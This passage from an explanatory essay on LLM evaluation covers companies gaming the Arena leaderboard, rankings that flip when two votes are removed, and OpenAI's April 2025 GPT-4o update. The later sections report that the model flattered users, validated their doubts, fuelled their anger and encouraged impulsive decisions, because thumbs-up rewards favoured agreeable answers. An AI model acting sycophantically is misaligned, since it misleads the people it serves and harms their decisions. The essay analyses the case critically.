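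The researchers' simulations are less convincing. In one place the researchers report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20, although more variants should bring a larger gain. The size of the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ from one another, and Arena says the researchers chose that amount arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 11 points means winning about 52% of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

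Arena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but the effect of voters' tastes remains. A company that tries 27 variants and keeps the one people like best is in effect training on their votes, and it will select longer answers or more emojis if those win. Later voters will have much the same tastes, so the score will stay high. Arena thinks it is good that its tests help companies find their best models. But when the experimental Llama 4 Maverick turned out to differ from the public version, Arena complained that Meta should have disclosed that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

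Access to Arena's data can have a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. This suggests that a model can improve much more at Arena-style comparisons than at other tasks, though the experiment doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of voters. Singh and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%.

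Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released version, and it now keeps a public list of retired models. But the April 2026 edition of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets companies test several variants and receive the results in private. Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was to publish every score permanently. Without that, as Willison argues, companies have an incentive to game the ranking, and the public can't see how many attempts a good score took.

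### Two votes out of 57,477

A rank can also depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the change.

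In an older collection of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes (0.003%) changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4. The second-ranked model had lost one battle to the model ranked 43rd and another to the model ranked 45th, and it moved into first place when those two votes were removed.

This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically level. The same happens in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. The votes are still useful, but the difference between first and second place in a close ranking means little. Huang and colleagues found that taking margins of error into account doesn't always help, because removing a few votes could also erase a lead that had looked statistically clear.

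MT-bench, which has 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, produced a much more stable ranking. Changing its top-ranked model took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. The researchers suggest that each vote is more informative when questions are designed to separate models and raters are more careful. MT-bench also compares only six models, which could leave wider gaps between them. Using AI judges instead of people didn't make rankings consistently more or less stable.

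### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Leaderboards use people's reactions to rank models, and companies also use those reactions to decide what to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a case where this went wrong.

On April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about a day.

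The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

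An invented example shows how a modest new signal can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. With the main signal alone and β = 0.1, the exact solution for RLHF divides the odds of the flattering answer by 20. If the developer averages the two signals, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher than the candid one, and training multiplies its odds by 2.7.

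OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new model. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Thumbs, A/B tests and side-by-side choices

The case involved three kinds of feedback that measure different things, although it is often treated as a warning about human feedback in general. A thumbs rating concerns a single answer. The user sees no alternative and applies a personal standard, so a thumbs-up means the answer was good enough for that user, not that it was better than another. Rating is also optional, so a candid answer that nobody rates adds nothing to the data.

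An A/B test gives different groups of users different models and compares measures such as the share of thumbs-up ratings or how often people come back. It can detect effects on behaviour over days, which a single vote can't. But most users see only one of the models, and people may use a model more because it is useful or because it is flattering.

A side-by-side comparison controls for the prompt and the person's mood. A candid answer may look better next to a gushing one, but the person may still prefer the gushing one. OpenAI lists side-by-side preferences among its A/B test measures, so they may have contributed to the favourable results, but it didn't publish separate figures for them. The case is therefore direct evidence about using thumbs ratings as a reward, and weaker evidence about comparisons.

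All three share a weakness, which is that people usually rate a response before they can see how its advice turns out. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A gardener who is told that their tomato plant will be fine, and that they are a natural with plants, may well press thumbs-up. Few people go back to change the rating if the plant dies.

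In May 2025 OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and promised further changes. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, so they aren't evidence of how well later launches went. The most significant is the promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good, which means a few testers who find a model's manner slightly off can outweigh thousands of users who like it.
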